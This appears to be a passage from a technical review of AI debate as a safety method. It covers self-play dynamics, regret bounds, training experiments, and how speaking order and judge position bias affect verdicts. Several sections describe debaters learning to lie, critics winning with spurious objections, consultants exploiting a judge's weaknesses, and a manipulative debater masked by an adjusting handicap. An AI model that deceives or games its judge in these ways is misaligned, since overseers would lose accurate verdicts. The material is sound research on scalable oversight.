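2. Since nobody lies any more, they forget how to expose lies.
3. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

The problem appears in a small symmetric game where each debater can be honest and able to expose lies, honest but out of practice at exposing them, or a liar.

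| Alice's chance of winning | Bob is honest and exposes lies | Bob is honest but out of practice | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest and exposes lies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alice is honest but out of practice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Alice lies | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

It is an equilibrium for both debaters to be honest and able to expose lies. But the first two rows differ only when Bob lies. While everyone is honest, a debater who loses the skill of exposing lies wins just as often as before, so the reward gives no incentive to keep it. If the debaters fail to use the skill in a share x of their debates, a liar wins with probability 0.1 + 0.6x. A debater gains by lying once x exceeds two thirds, and until then the loss of skill does not show up in the win rates.

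If one network plays both debaters, the average win rate stays at one half while the network learns to lie, and only the judge's accuracy falls. Irving and colleagues mention that training against a pool of opponents from earlier stages can sometimes prevent cycles between honesty and lying. The pool would contain some liars, so exposing lies would keep earning a reward. They add that a pool isn't always necessary. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used one, but later versions did not.

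A steady win rate can hide changes in both players, so Kenton and colleagues also matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Alice improved until about 40% of the way through training and Bob until about 25%. After that the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycles. This is encouraging, but their design made the second step of the feared cycle unlikely, because Bob's reward gave him an incentive to keep looking for flaws however honest Alice became.

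### Why random play is harder to learn

In an alternating debate, every position has a best statement, and a debater who has found it can keep using it without harm even if the opponent knows. In a simultaneous debate, the best strategy may be to choose between statements at random, with a set probability for each, as in the earlier example with two pieces of evidence and two rebuttals.

At equilibrium, both pieces of evidence are equally likely to win, so the honest debater's results give her no reason to use them equally often. Her only reason to keep the odds even is that the liar punishes uneven ones, and the liar is still learning too. Suppose she starts by always showing evidence 1. The liar learns to prepare the matching rebuttal, rebuttal 1, and her chance of winning drops to 40%. She switches to evidence 2 and wins 90% of the time until the liar switches too. Then she goes back to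 evidence 1.

If each stage lasts equally long, both debaters use each of their options half the time, and the honest debater wins 65% of the debates, as at equilibrium. But neither debater learns to choose at random. If training stops and the latest network is kept, that debater always picks the same option, which the next opponent can exploit. Kovařík and Lisý's use of average results, described earlier, addresses this problem in small games, but a debate has far too many possible statements to keep a running average for each.

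### Learning in games with too many statements

In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) study how fast debaters could learn in such enormous games. They measure learning by regret, the gap between a player's results over a series of debates and those of the best single choice in hindsight. If a debater in a symmetric game has an average regret of 0.05 per debate, she wins at least 45% of the time against any opponent, because some fixed choice would have won at least half the time. If both players have low regret, their average play approaches an equilibrium, as in the single matrix games of Kovařík and Lisý.

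Ordinary learning methods must go through all N possible statements, which is infeasible for language. Chen and colleagues instead assume that the debater can consult an oracle, a procedure that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. In practice, a language model would serve as the oracle.

A learner who relies on exact best replies and runs in a reasonable time can have regret as large as the square root of N, by an earlier theorem that the paper cites. The example with two pieces of evidence suggests why, since an opponent who knows the history can foresee an exact best reply to it. The learner can avoid this by adding random noise to the score of every statement before choosing the best one, which makes the choice unpredictable among statements that have done about equally well. With suitable noise, expected regret grows no faster than √(T ln N).

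For statements of 1,000 bits, roughly the length of a short sentence, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Its square root is 2⁵⁰⁰, but its natural logarithm is only 693. Ignoring a constant factor, average regret falls to 0.05 after 693/0.05², or about 277,000, debates. Statements twice as long need twice as many debates.

This bound comes from older work. The paper's new theorem gives a method that also limits internal regret, meaning what a player could have gained by replacing one particular statement with another every time it came up. With high probability, the same bound of order √(T ln N) applies to both kinds of regret, and the computing time per debate doesn't grow in proportion to N. Internal regret matters in games that are not zero-sum, such as the human debates of Michael and colleagues, which used logarithmic scores. If both players keep it low, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium,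 in which neither player would gain by deviating from the choices the shared pattern of play gives them.

The theorems assume an oracle that finds the best possible argument in a single step, although finding good arguments is most of the difficulty in real debates. They also treat each debate as one simultaneous choice. In a debate of two rounds, a full plan consists of an opening and a reply to each of the opponent's N possible openings. The logarithm of the number of plans is (N + 1) ln N, which makes the bound too large to be useful. Finally, the theorems only concern whether the debaters reach an equilibrium, so they don't rule out one in which the judge rewards falsehoods and a debater with low regret learns to tell them.

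Chen and colleagues also tested noise in debates between copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on 100 questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. They added noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, and let the debaters sample words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. With both kinds of noise, the judge gave the correct answer more often than with neither (p = 0.045 in a one-sided test). This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the researchers compared three noisy versions with the control. The debaters also did no learning, so the experiment doesn't test the theorems.

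### Training debaters by self-play

The first experiment to show that debate training can make a judge more accurate used simultaneous turns. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater wrote an opening without seeing the other's, then read both openings and wrote a second speech. The experimenters assigned one debater the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, and presented the debaters to the judge in random order.

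The model first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated itself. Whenever the debater in training had to speak, it generated two alternative speeches, and the debate continued from each. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo tuned to give realistic probabilities, reported its confidence at the end of every branch. Training then made the model more likely to produce the speech that led to higher confidence. Each debate contained one comparison in the first round and two in the second, because the first had already split the debate in two. Training covered both sides of 1,252 questions, which gave 7,512 comparisons in each of two passes. It never used the correct answers as a reward.

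The researchers compared debate with three versions of consultancy, in which a model argues for an assigned answer without ever seeing an opponent:

| Method | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant, who defends the correct answer half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | One consultant for each answer, separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
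| Double consultancy | Both consultants together | 75% |
| Debate | Both debaters, who have read each other's openings | 77% |

These figures are averages over several stages of training on 433 test questions. In a tournament between the stages, the debater's win rate rose from 31% before self-play to 67% after it. Judge accuracy on the model's debates with itself rose by four percentage points over the same period, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The consultants also became more persuasive. The judge sided with them 36% of the time before training and about half the time afterwards, but its accuracy did not improve.

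By the end of training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as at the start, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' new skills also worked on another judge. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the trained judge's weaknesses.

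There was little sign that the debaters helped the judge by refuting each other. Double consultancy, which allows no replies, came within two points of debate, and the judge was as accurate after one speech from each debater as after two. Most of the gain over single consultancy seems to come from comparing cases for both answers. Training against an opponent may still have mattered, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-supported one. The earlier runs that samarnesen describes were less favourable to debate. There too the judge became more accurate as the debaters improved, but the same happened with the consultancy baselines.

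Two years later, Kenton and colleagues trained a much more capable model on a task where it could choose its own answer. At its best, the model solved 74.7% of the test problems when trained against a critic and 72.6% when trained alone. It solved 77.3% when trained on the true answers, which would not exist for the tasks that debate is for. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and training on the true answers. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, which slowed training. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver brought no improvement over training alone, so the benefit seems to depend on both sides adapting.

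Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar project from the same year, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Carro and colleagues reviewed this work in October 2026 and call debate a promising way to train models, but they consider the exploitation of judges an unsolved problem. These experiments also don't test the honest equilibrium that Irving and colleagues hope for, because Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers and Kenton and colleagues gave the critic a different job.

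## When debaters alternate, does the first or the last speaker gain?

If the verdict depends only on what the debaters have said, the second speaker gains. Irving and colleagues measured this advantage in 2018 with a judge that couldn't tell who had moved first. A judge who reads the statements one after another may also have a position bias, which can add to the second speaker's advantage or outweigh it. In experiments with such judges, the second speaker won more often before an AI judge in 2025, but the first speaker won more often before human judges in 2026. The way the researchers set up the debates may partly explain both results.

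An order advantage arises while the debaters write, whereas a position bias arises while the judge reads. The two effects are hard to tell apart in an ordinary alternating debate because the second speaker also comes second on the page. If the second speaker wins 55% of debates between equal opponents, the cause could be an order advantage of five percentage points, or an order advantage of fifteen points partly offset by the judge's ten-point bias towards the first speaker.

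### A judge that cannot see the order

In the 2018 experiment, the pixel game described earlier, one debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Language models could not yet hold a useful debate at the time. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters revealed four or six pixels in total, and could reveal only pixels from the pen stroke. The judge was an image classifier that Irving and colleagues had trained on random selections of such pixels. It named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% of the time from six.

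A search program chose the moves for both debaters, which had no training. Before each move, it tried 10,000 continuations of the game and used the judge to score each outcome. The win rates therefore approximate those of the best possible play and don't depend on any habits learned in training.

Without precommitment, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit. With precommitment, the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel, and the judge compared only the two digits the debaters claimed. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any succeeded.

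| Pixels | Does the liar commit to a digit? | Honest debater wins when speaking first | Honest debater wins when speaking second | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 17.4 |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 2.9 |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 14.1 |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 3.0 |

The honest debater did better speaking second in all four comparisons, as expected from the strategy-stealing argument. These differences measure only order advantage, because the judge couldn't see the order of moves and so couldn't have a position bias.

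Without precommitment, the order of moves could determine whether debate worked much better than showing the judge random pixels. With four pixels, an honest debater who spoke first won 51.0% of the time, only 2.8 points above the judge's 48.2% accuracy with random pixels. The margin was 20 points when the honest debater spoke second.

Precommitment cut the difference to about three points because it helped the honest debater more in the weaker position, speaking first. With four pixels, it added 33 points when the honest debater spoke first and 18 when they spoke second. A liar who speaks second and hasn't named a digit can respond to each honest pixel by switching to a wrong digit that still fits. Once the liar has claimed an 8, much of that information is useless. But precommitment also makes the honest debater's job easier, since they have to rule out only one false digit instead of nine.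 This experiment can't separate the two effects because precommitment introduces both at once.

The three remaining points are small even for this experiment. When the researchers tried to reduce the randomness of the search by averaging each lie over three games instead of playing it once, the honest debater's overall win rate rose by 1.2 points with six pixels and 1.4 with four.

Irving and colleagues consider the version with precommitment closer to the debates they have in mind, where both sides state their answers before arguing. The figure of three points may still be too low for debates in ordinary language, because a liar who has committed to Bali can choose any reason for going there after hearing the objection to the last one, while a liar who has committed to a digit can only choose which pixels to reveal.

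### Four language models on moral questions

In 2025, Carro and colleagues tested the effect of speaking order in debates between language models. The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge. The questions had no agreed answer. One asked whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The researchers started with 300 questions and kept the 145 on which no model changed its view when they reworded the question.

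In the alternating debates, the first speaker chose a side and the other model defended the opposite one. Each made three statements of up to about 200 words. The two models then debated the question again with the other one speaking first. This gave 290 debates for each of the six pairs of models. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of each pair's debates.

In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won far more than that. Out of 290 debates, a count has to reach about 162, or 56%, to differ significantly from one half at the usual 5% level. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most one-sided pair, in which o3 won 76% of the debates. Speaking order can change fewer results when the debaters differ greatly in skill, but this can explain only part of the exception. An order effect strong enough to turn an even contest into a 60–40 one would,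 at the same size in log-odds, still give the second speaker about 57% of the debates in a pair this uneven.

Carro and colleagues attribute the result to the second speaker's extra chance to attack and to the last word, which nobody can answer and which may sway the judge. The extra chance to attack is an order advantage, while the last word could be an order advantage or a position bias. The researchers could present the two arguments of each round in either order in their simultaneous debates, but not in the alternating ones, where swapping them would have made the judge read replies before the statements they answered. The experiment therefore measures order advantage and position bias together.

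A third cause may be that the openers chose their own sides. Before choosing, the opener read a description of the judge, for example as a vindictive person who favors vigilante justice. The researchers wrote each description to clash with the opener's own view, and the models often switched sides to suit it. The real judge had no such persona and was instructed to stay objective. Openers who adapted to the imaginary judge may therefore often have taken the side that the real judge found harder to accept, leaving the easier side to the second speaker.

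The real judge leaned towards particular answers. Across the twelve alternating debates on a question, it chose its more frequent answer 85.9% of the time on average, whereas coin tosses would give about 61%. Suppose the opener argued for the answer the judge favoured less in 60% of debates, and the judge followed its leaning in 85.9% of them. The second speaker would then win 0.6 × 0.859 + 0.4 × 0.141, or about 57%, which would be a significant result even if speaking order had no effect.

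Carro and colleagues argue that their design rules out such effects because every model opened half of the debates. But speaking order can still be tied to side. If both models choose the same side when they open, the second speaker defends the other side both times. The cleanest evidence in this data would come from questions on which the two models chose opposite sides when opening, because each model then defends the same side in both debates and only the speaking order changes.

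The second speaker's advantage had little effect on the ranking of the models, since all of them spoke second equally often. On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, o3 scored 107.6 in the alternating debates and 110.7 in the simultaneous ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 came second in both formats. The two weakest models changed places, with GPT-4o ahead in simultaneous debates and Gemini 2.0 Flash ahead in alternating ones.

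### Human judges and detective stories

The only one of these experiments with human judges found that they favored the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read one debate each and decide who had committed a crime. The debates came from four short detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an account of the case, made an accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The judges had not read the story and earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct verdict.

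The main purpose was to test rhetorical tricks. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to make them longer, fill them with jargon, build in a logical fallacy or keep returning to an early piece of evidence. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used the trick. Speaking order, which was not among the hypotheses they had registered in advance, appeared to matter more:

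| Result | When that side spoke first | When that side spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| Judges chose the true side, all debates | 63% | 41% |
| Judges chose the true side, debates without tricks | 75% | 32% |
| Judges chose the side using a trick | 67% | 50% |

All three rows reflect judges' preference for whichever side spoke first. Judges chose the first speaker in about 61% of all debates and in 71% of those without tricks. This preference raised accuracy when the first speaker was right and lowered it when the first speaker was wrong. Overall, the judges were right only about 52% of the time.

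The second speaker lost more often despite having the last word. If this preference for the first speaker is real, it is mainly a position bias, because the second speaker had little to gain from the turn-taking. The researchers fixed in advance which facts each speech would use. They told the debaters to make their accusations without answering the other side, and to aim their rebuttals at a prepared summary of the opposing case instead of its actual wording.

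The first speaker might benefit here because the judges knew nothing about the case until the first speech, which described it using facts that suited the speaker. They then heard the second account with the first already in mind. The opening speech would have less of this influence in a debate about a text or problem that the judge can see from the start.

### Speaking order or the choice of stories?

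In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the order never changed within a story. In *The Diamond Necklace*, for example, every judge heard the accusation against the real thief first. Liu and colleagues hold that this balance lets them estimate the effect of speaking order cleanly, but the comparison between 63% and 41% also compares one pair of stories with the other.

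Several figures from the study help distinguish the two explanations. The human judges' accuracy on each story is based on the 242 people whose written reasons the researchers analysed. The readers are visitors to the website that published the stories, who read the full text without a debate. Their column shows the culprit's share of the "guilty" votes cast for either the culprit or the innocent suspect. The last column shows how six AI models judged the version of each debate without tricks.

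| Story | True side speaks | Human judges right | Readers' votes for the culprit | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |

The third column gives a reason to doubt that speaking order had an effect. The true side spoke second in both of the last two stories, yet judges were right 22 points more often in one than in the other, so stories can differ by as much as the supposed effect even when the order is the same. There are six ways to pick two stories out of four, so if order made no difference and the two stories where the true side spoke first had been chosen at random, they would have been the two easiest one time in six. Liu and colleagues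 report a probability below one in a thousand, but they calculated it as if the 369 judges were independent, without accounting for there being only four stories.

The readers' votes support Liu and colleagues. Readers gave the culprit an average of 68% of their votes on the first two stories and 72% on the last two, which suggests that the first two were not easier to solve. Where the true side spoke first, the debate judges did 12 points worse than the readers on one story and 13 points better on the other. Where it spoke second, they did 29 and 35 points worse.

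However, each debate used only part of its story. A language model selected two pieces of evidence for and against each suspect, and its selection may have favored the true side more in some cases than in others. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the thief's pointed heels left marks in the carpet. Judges who based their verdict on physical evidence in that case were right 85% of the time, and the others were right 25% of the time. Judges of the last two stories rarely cited physical evidence. The true side may have won more often in the first two debates because it had physical evidence to cite.

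The AI judges read the same speeches in the same order but chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. If the first speakers had simply given better speeches, the AI judges would probably have preferred them too. This again suggests a human preference for the first speaker, but 24 verdicts on four debates are too few to be sure that the AI judges had any preference.

These judges seem more likely than not to have favored the first speaker, but four stories are too few to establish by how much. The 43-point difference in debates without tricks is especially uncertain because it comes from 72 judges and just four transcripts.

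### Position bias in AI judges

Researchers can measure position bias directly by giving a judge the same arguments in both orders. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on legal disputes argued by AI advocates and decided by AI models. Reversing the order of the parties showed that eight of the judge models significantly favoured one position.

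The reversal also affected judges without a clear preference for either position. Reversing the order changed 13.8% of the decisions made by GPT-5.1 at a low reasoning setting, although this judge chose the party presented first 52.6% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. Some decisions moved towards the first party and others towards the second, nearly cancelling out. A 50% win rate for each position therefore doesn't prove that a judge ignores the order. Researchers also have to count how many verdicts change when they swap the arguments.

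*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), often cited for the view that AI judges favour the last speaker, reported that GPT-3.5 tended to favour the side that closed a debate. This result is mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. A preference for the closing side in finished transcripts also need not be a position bias, because that side may have earned its win with a good final reply.

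The judge's prompt can matter as well. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), language models ranked the arguments in online debates better for some parts of a debate than for others. The gap shrank when the prompt included worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The study measured how well the models rated single arguments, so it doesn't show which debater would have benefited.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

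The three main experiments gave the second speaker different opportunities and showed the order to different kinds of judge.

| Experiment | Could the second speaker use what the first had said? | Could the judge see the order? | What the result reflects | Who won more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | Yes | No | Order advantage | Second speaker |
| Carro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Order advantage, position bias and possibly the openers' choice of side | Second speaker |
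| Liu and colleagues | Hardly | Yes | Mainly position bias, and possibly the choice of stories | First speaker |

The first and last rows don't contradict each other. By the minimax inequality, seeing the opponent's statement can't make a debater who plays well worse off, as long as the judge cares only about content. This kind of order advantage can therefore favour only the second speaker, if it favours anyone. Game theory can't be used to predict which speaker a position bias will favour, and it could be either one. Liu and colleagues scripted the speeches, which removed most of what the second speaker could gain from listening and gave the judges' reading habits more influence on the outcome.

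Turn order may also affect human and AI judges differently. In the detective debates, people leaned towards the first speaker, while the AI models, if anything, leaned towards the second. Carro and colleagues used a single AI judge, and the legal experiment found that AI judges vary, so their judge's bias may not be shared by human judges or by other AI judges. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that a strong agent has more influence on a group discussion when it speaks first, but agents in such a group aren't trying to refute each other in front of a judge, so this doesn't settle which speaker gains in a debate.

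### How to separate the causes

Three versions of the same debate are enough to separate order advantage from position bias. In each version, two copies of one model debate every question twice, with the answers swapped between seats the second time. The win rates below are invented to show the calculation.

| Version | What Bob has seen when he writes | Where Bob's statements appear | Bob wins |
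|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only earlier rounds | Above Alice's | 55% |
| B | Only earlier rounds | Below Alice's | 45% |
| C | Earlier rounds and Alice's latest statement | Below Alice's | 58% |

Versions A and B contain the same words, so the drop from 55% to 45% can only come from the judge's position bias. Bob's statements appear in the same place in versions B and C, so the rise from 45% to 58% is what he gains from speaking second. An experimenter who ran only version C would report an eight-point advantage for the second speaker, because the judge's preference for whoever appears first would hide part of the true thirteen-point advantage.

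This calculation assumes that the position bias is equally strong in B and C, but a judge might pay more attention to the lower statement when it answers the one above it. In a debate with one statement each, the experimenter can test this assumption by adding a fourth version, in which Bob has read Alice's statement but must not mention it, and the judge reads Bob's statement first. This test doesn't work for longer debates, because the replies would make no sense in reverse order.

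Version C also leaves open whether Bob gains from hearing Alice's statements or from having the last word. Giving Alice one more statement at the end would help to tell which. If Bob's advantage disappears, it probably came from having the last word.

The number of questions is as important as the number of judges. Carro and colleagues used 145 questions, which is plenty, but let the opening speakers choose their sides. Liu and colleagues had enough judges but only four stories. Their debates would be easy to test again, because the scripted speeches hardly depend on one another and would still make sense with the sides swapped. With about 185 judges for each order, spread evenly over the same stories, the standard error of the difference would be about five points. A true effect of 20 points would then be easy to detect for these four stories, but testing whether it holds for others would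 require more stories.

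## How can an advantage from speaking order be removed?

Irving and colleagues suggested three remedies in 2018. The debaters can speak at the same time, they can debate twice and swap seats, or one seat can have a fixed handicap, as in Go. Simultaneous debates may be noisier and harder to learn from, a second debate doubles the reading, and a handicap works only if the judge gives scores instead of just naming a winner. Experimenters have since added methods that take fewer resources, but some of these leave the advantage in place and only spread it evenly.

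### Simultaneous statements

Simultaneous turns remove the order advantage because neither debater can fit a statement to what the other says in the same turn. But each then has to guess what the other will say. In the earlier example with two pieces of evidence and two rebuttals, the honest debater wins a simultaneous debate with probability 0.9 if the liar prepared the wrong rebuttal and 0.4 if the liar prepared the right one. She may have argued equally well in both cases, so a debater who learns from such verdicts needs many of them to tell a good argument from a lucky one.

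Khan, Hughes and colleagues made the two debaters' situations almost identical in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters argued about short stories in three simultaneous rounds. They received nearly the same prompts, and each saw a transcript with its own arguments first. The judge still had to read one debater before the other, so a position bias could remain.

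### Showing the judge both orders

Khan and colleagues had their AI judges read every debate twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time. Averaging the two verdicts cancels a position bias that is equally strong in both orders. Suppose an unbiased judge would give Alice log-odds of 1, or 73%, but the actual judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whoever comes first. This judge gives Alice 88% when she is first and 50% when she is second. The two log-odds average to 1, the unbiased value. Averaging the percentages instead gives 69%, which is slightly too close to 50%, but the winner is always the same as with averaged log-odds.

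Averaging a judge's verdicts from both speaking orders can be fair to the debaters and still give no information about which answer is correct. If a judge always gives 98% to whoever comes first, the two verdicts average to 50% on every question. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, one of their judges, was usually less confident when swapping the answers reversed its verdict, but in 25% of these cases it stayed more than 98% confident. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders had little effect on the judge's accuracy. Both results come from models that are now old, but averaging verdicts doesn't make any judge better at weighing arguments.

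Once people have read a debate, they can't read it afresh in the other order. In the 2026 experiments of Carro and colleagues, swapping the order turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates, and each participant judged only one. This design can cancel position bias in the average over many judges, but the bias remains in each person's verdict.

### Why an alternating transcript can't be reordered

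In the alternating vacation debate, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes two weeks. If an experimenter moves Bob's statement above Alice's, the judge reads a solution to a problem nobody has mentioned yet. Alice then appears to raise an objection that Bob has already answered, which makes her look careless.

Reordering the transcript, even if it stayed readable, wouldn't remove whatever Bob gained by seeing Alice's statement before writing his own. It could only change how the judge reads the debate.

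The alternative is to hold a new debate with the other debater opening. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) did this for the alternating debates in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. But a new debate also contains new arguments, so a change in the verdict may be due to the wording rather than the order.

### Two debates with exchanged seats

Irving and colleagues proposed that the judge read two debates, one opened by each debater, and decide who did better overall. Let m be the log-odds that Alice's case deserves and c the advantage of speaking second. Alice receives m − c in the debate she opens and m + c in the other, so the average is m. This works without measuring c or knowing which seat it favours, and c may differ from question to question. The average removes both order advantage and position bias, because the second speaker also comes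 second on the page.

The debaters have to start the second debate with no memory of the first. Otherwise each would already know the other's case, and the speaking positions would no longer be comparable.

If two debaters debate twice, swapping speaking order, and the judge only names a winner each time, many pairs of debates end in a draw. When second speakers win 60% of evenly matched debates, each debater wins once in 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the pairs. This rises to 82% when second speakers win 90%. Graded verdicts avoid most of these draws. In the tournament that samarnesen used to compare finished models, two models debated, then exchanged answers and debated again, and the model with the higher average confidence from the judge won.

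Researchers can also run paired debates on a sample of questions to check whether they need a remedy. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) reports such a check. AI agents debated whether a text was relevant to a search query, once with the case for relevance first and once with the case against it first. Of 676 final labels, 654 stayed the same. Of the 22 that changed, 14 went against the side that spoke first and 8 went with it, a split that chance could easily produce. However, the check covered only cases in which the agents reached a consensus, which is probably where speaking order matters least.

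### A handicap for the second speaker

In Go, the player who moves second receives extra points, called komi, to offset the first player's advantage. Irving and colleagues put komi at 6.5 points. A debate could do the same, using log-odds as the points.

1. Hold many debates between equally able debaters, with each seat defending the true answer equally often. Suppose the second speaker wins 60% of them.
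2. Convert this to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The second seat is worth ln(1.5), or about 0.405, in log-odds.
3. Subtract 0.405 from the second speaker's log-odds in every later verdict. This is the same as dividing their odds by 1.5.

If the judge is 58% confident in the second speaker, the odds are 0.58/0.42, or 1.38. Dividing by 1.5 gives 0.92, a probability of about 48%, so the first speaker wins.

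| Judge's verdict for the second speaker | After the handicap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 58% | 48% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 95% | 93% |

The handicap changes the winner only when the verdict lies between 50% and 60%. A judge who just names a winner never gives such a verdict, and Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask people for smooth scores. They note that noisy judgments can replace scores if the noise is large enough relative to the advantage. In their 2026 training runs, Kenton and colleagues sampled an AI judge eight times and used the share of votes as the reward, so six votes out of eight earned 0.75. On that scale, the handicap would decide only 4–4 ties, because five votes for the second speaker make 62.5%, which is still a win after the deduction. If the judge gives the second speaker all eight votes every time, the handicap cannot correct the advantage, since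 no finite handicap changes a score of 100%.

### When the calibration fails

The calculation treats a win rate of 60% as though the judge had been 60% confident in each evenly matched debate. Suppose the judge is instead 95% confident in the second speaker in 60% of these debates and 95% confident in the first speaker in the rest. The handicap lowers the judge's confidence in the second speaker only from 95% to 93%, or from 5% to about 3%, so the second speaker still wins 60% of the time. The untrained judge that samarnesen describes behaved somewhat like this, with probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. Fine-tuning on human verdicts made its probabilities much more accurate. With an overconfident judge, it is safer to subtract the median of the judge's log-odds in evenly matched debates, so that each side wins half of them.

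A single handicap also assumes that the second seat is worth the same in every debate. The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits shows how badly this can fail. Half the difference in log-odds between the honest debater's results in the two seats is an estimate of c:

| Does the liar commit to a digit? | c with 4 pixels | c with 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Yes | 0.12 | 0.15 |

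The number of pixels hardly affects c, but c falls by more than half when the liar has to commit to a digit. A handicap calibrated on the version without this commitment would be too large for the version with it, and would put the second speaker at a disadvantage.

A handicap calibrated on one judge can even penalize the wrong speaker when another judge is used. In Liu and colleagues' study, human judges chose the first speaker in about 61% of debates. If this was due to speaking order and not the choice of stories, an average second speaker would win 39% of the time, and a handicap calibrated on a judge that favors second speakers would lower that to 30%.

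Debaters may also change their behaviour in response to the handicap. A second speaker at 55% before the last statement is ahead without the handicap but behind with it, so it has a new reason to gamble. A designer could recalibrate regularly, but this can hide a debater that is learning to manipulate the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest that such a debater might be detectable because it always wins when it speaks first. A handicap that adjusts automatically would start to offset those wins, making the manipulation harder to detect.

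Deducting a fixed amount from a debater's reward has little effect on what it learns in training, since the same statements still get the highest reward. Kenton and colleagues instead tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. Their critic always spoke after the solver, and the two couldn't swap places because they had different jobs. Limiting words worked, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors clearly, and Kenton and colleagues call for a less restrictive way to balance the game.

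### Simultaneous openings and alternating replies

Michael and colleagues used simultaneous turns only for the opening statements. They wanted to keep the first speaker from framing the whole debate, and to make the dishonest debater invent a convincing account without first seeing the honest one. The debaters then took turns, because a judge can more easily follow replies to what the other debater has just said.

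This removes the order advantage where an early commitment matters most and avoids some of the guesswork of a fully simultaneous debate. But debater B still replied to debater A in every later round and spoke last whenever the judge stopped. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or just after changing their minds, before anyone could answer the argument that persuaded them.

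### Random seats

The easiest remedy is to assign speaking positions at random. Michael and colleagues randomly assigned their debaters to the two answers, so neither position always had the correct one. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026), a study of discussions among AI agents, reports shuffling the order of turns in two of its formats to avoid "fixed-order artifacts". In another format, the order is partly random but also depends on a judge's scores, so the agents don't all have the same chance of each place.

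A fair draw for speaking order gives equally able debaters the same expected number of wins, but luck can still favour one of them in a short series. In ten debates, Alice has a 17% chance of speaking second at least seven times. If second speakers win 60% of the time, speaking second seven times gives her 5.4 expected wins instead of 5. Having each debater speak first five times and second five times removes this difference.

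Neither method corrects the verdicts. Suppose the case for the true answer deserves 55%, the second seat is worth 0.405, and the judge declares whoever is above 50% the winner. The truthful side wins with 65% if it speaks second but loses with 45% if it speaks first, so the draw for seats decides the verdict and the judge is right half the time. With a correct handicap, or with two debates in which the sides exchange seats, the truthful side would win every time. If its case deserves 65%, it wins from either seat, with 74% speaking second and 55% speaking first. Random seats therefore leave errors on close questions, where the judge most needs help.

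Balancing the seats has the same limit. Liu and colleagues balanced them across their stories and included a constant in their statistical model for the judges' tendency to choose the side that spoke first. They did this to keep speaking order from distorting their estimate of how well the rhetorical tricks worked, but neither step changed any verdict.

The table sets each remedy against the order advantage, the judge's position bias, and unequal win rates between equally able debaters.

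| Remedy | Order advantage | Position bias | Unequal win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous statements | Prevents it | Leaves it | Leaves those due to position bias |
| Simultaneous statements, judged in both orders | Prevents it | Cancels it if equally strong in both orders | Evens them out |
| Simultaneous openings, alternating replies | Prevents it in the openings only | Leaves it | May reduce them |
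| Two debates with exchanged seats | Cancels it in the combined verdict | Cancels it in the combined verdict | Evens them out |
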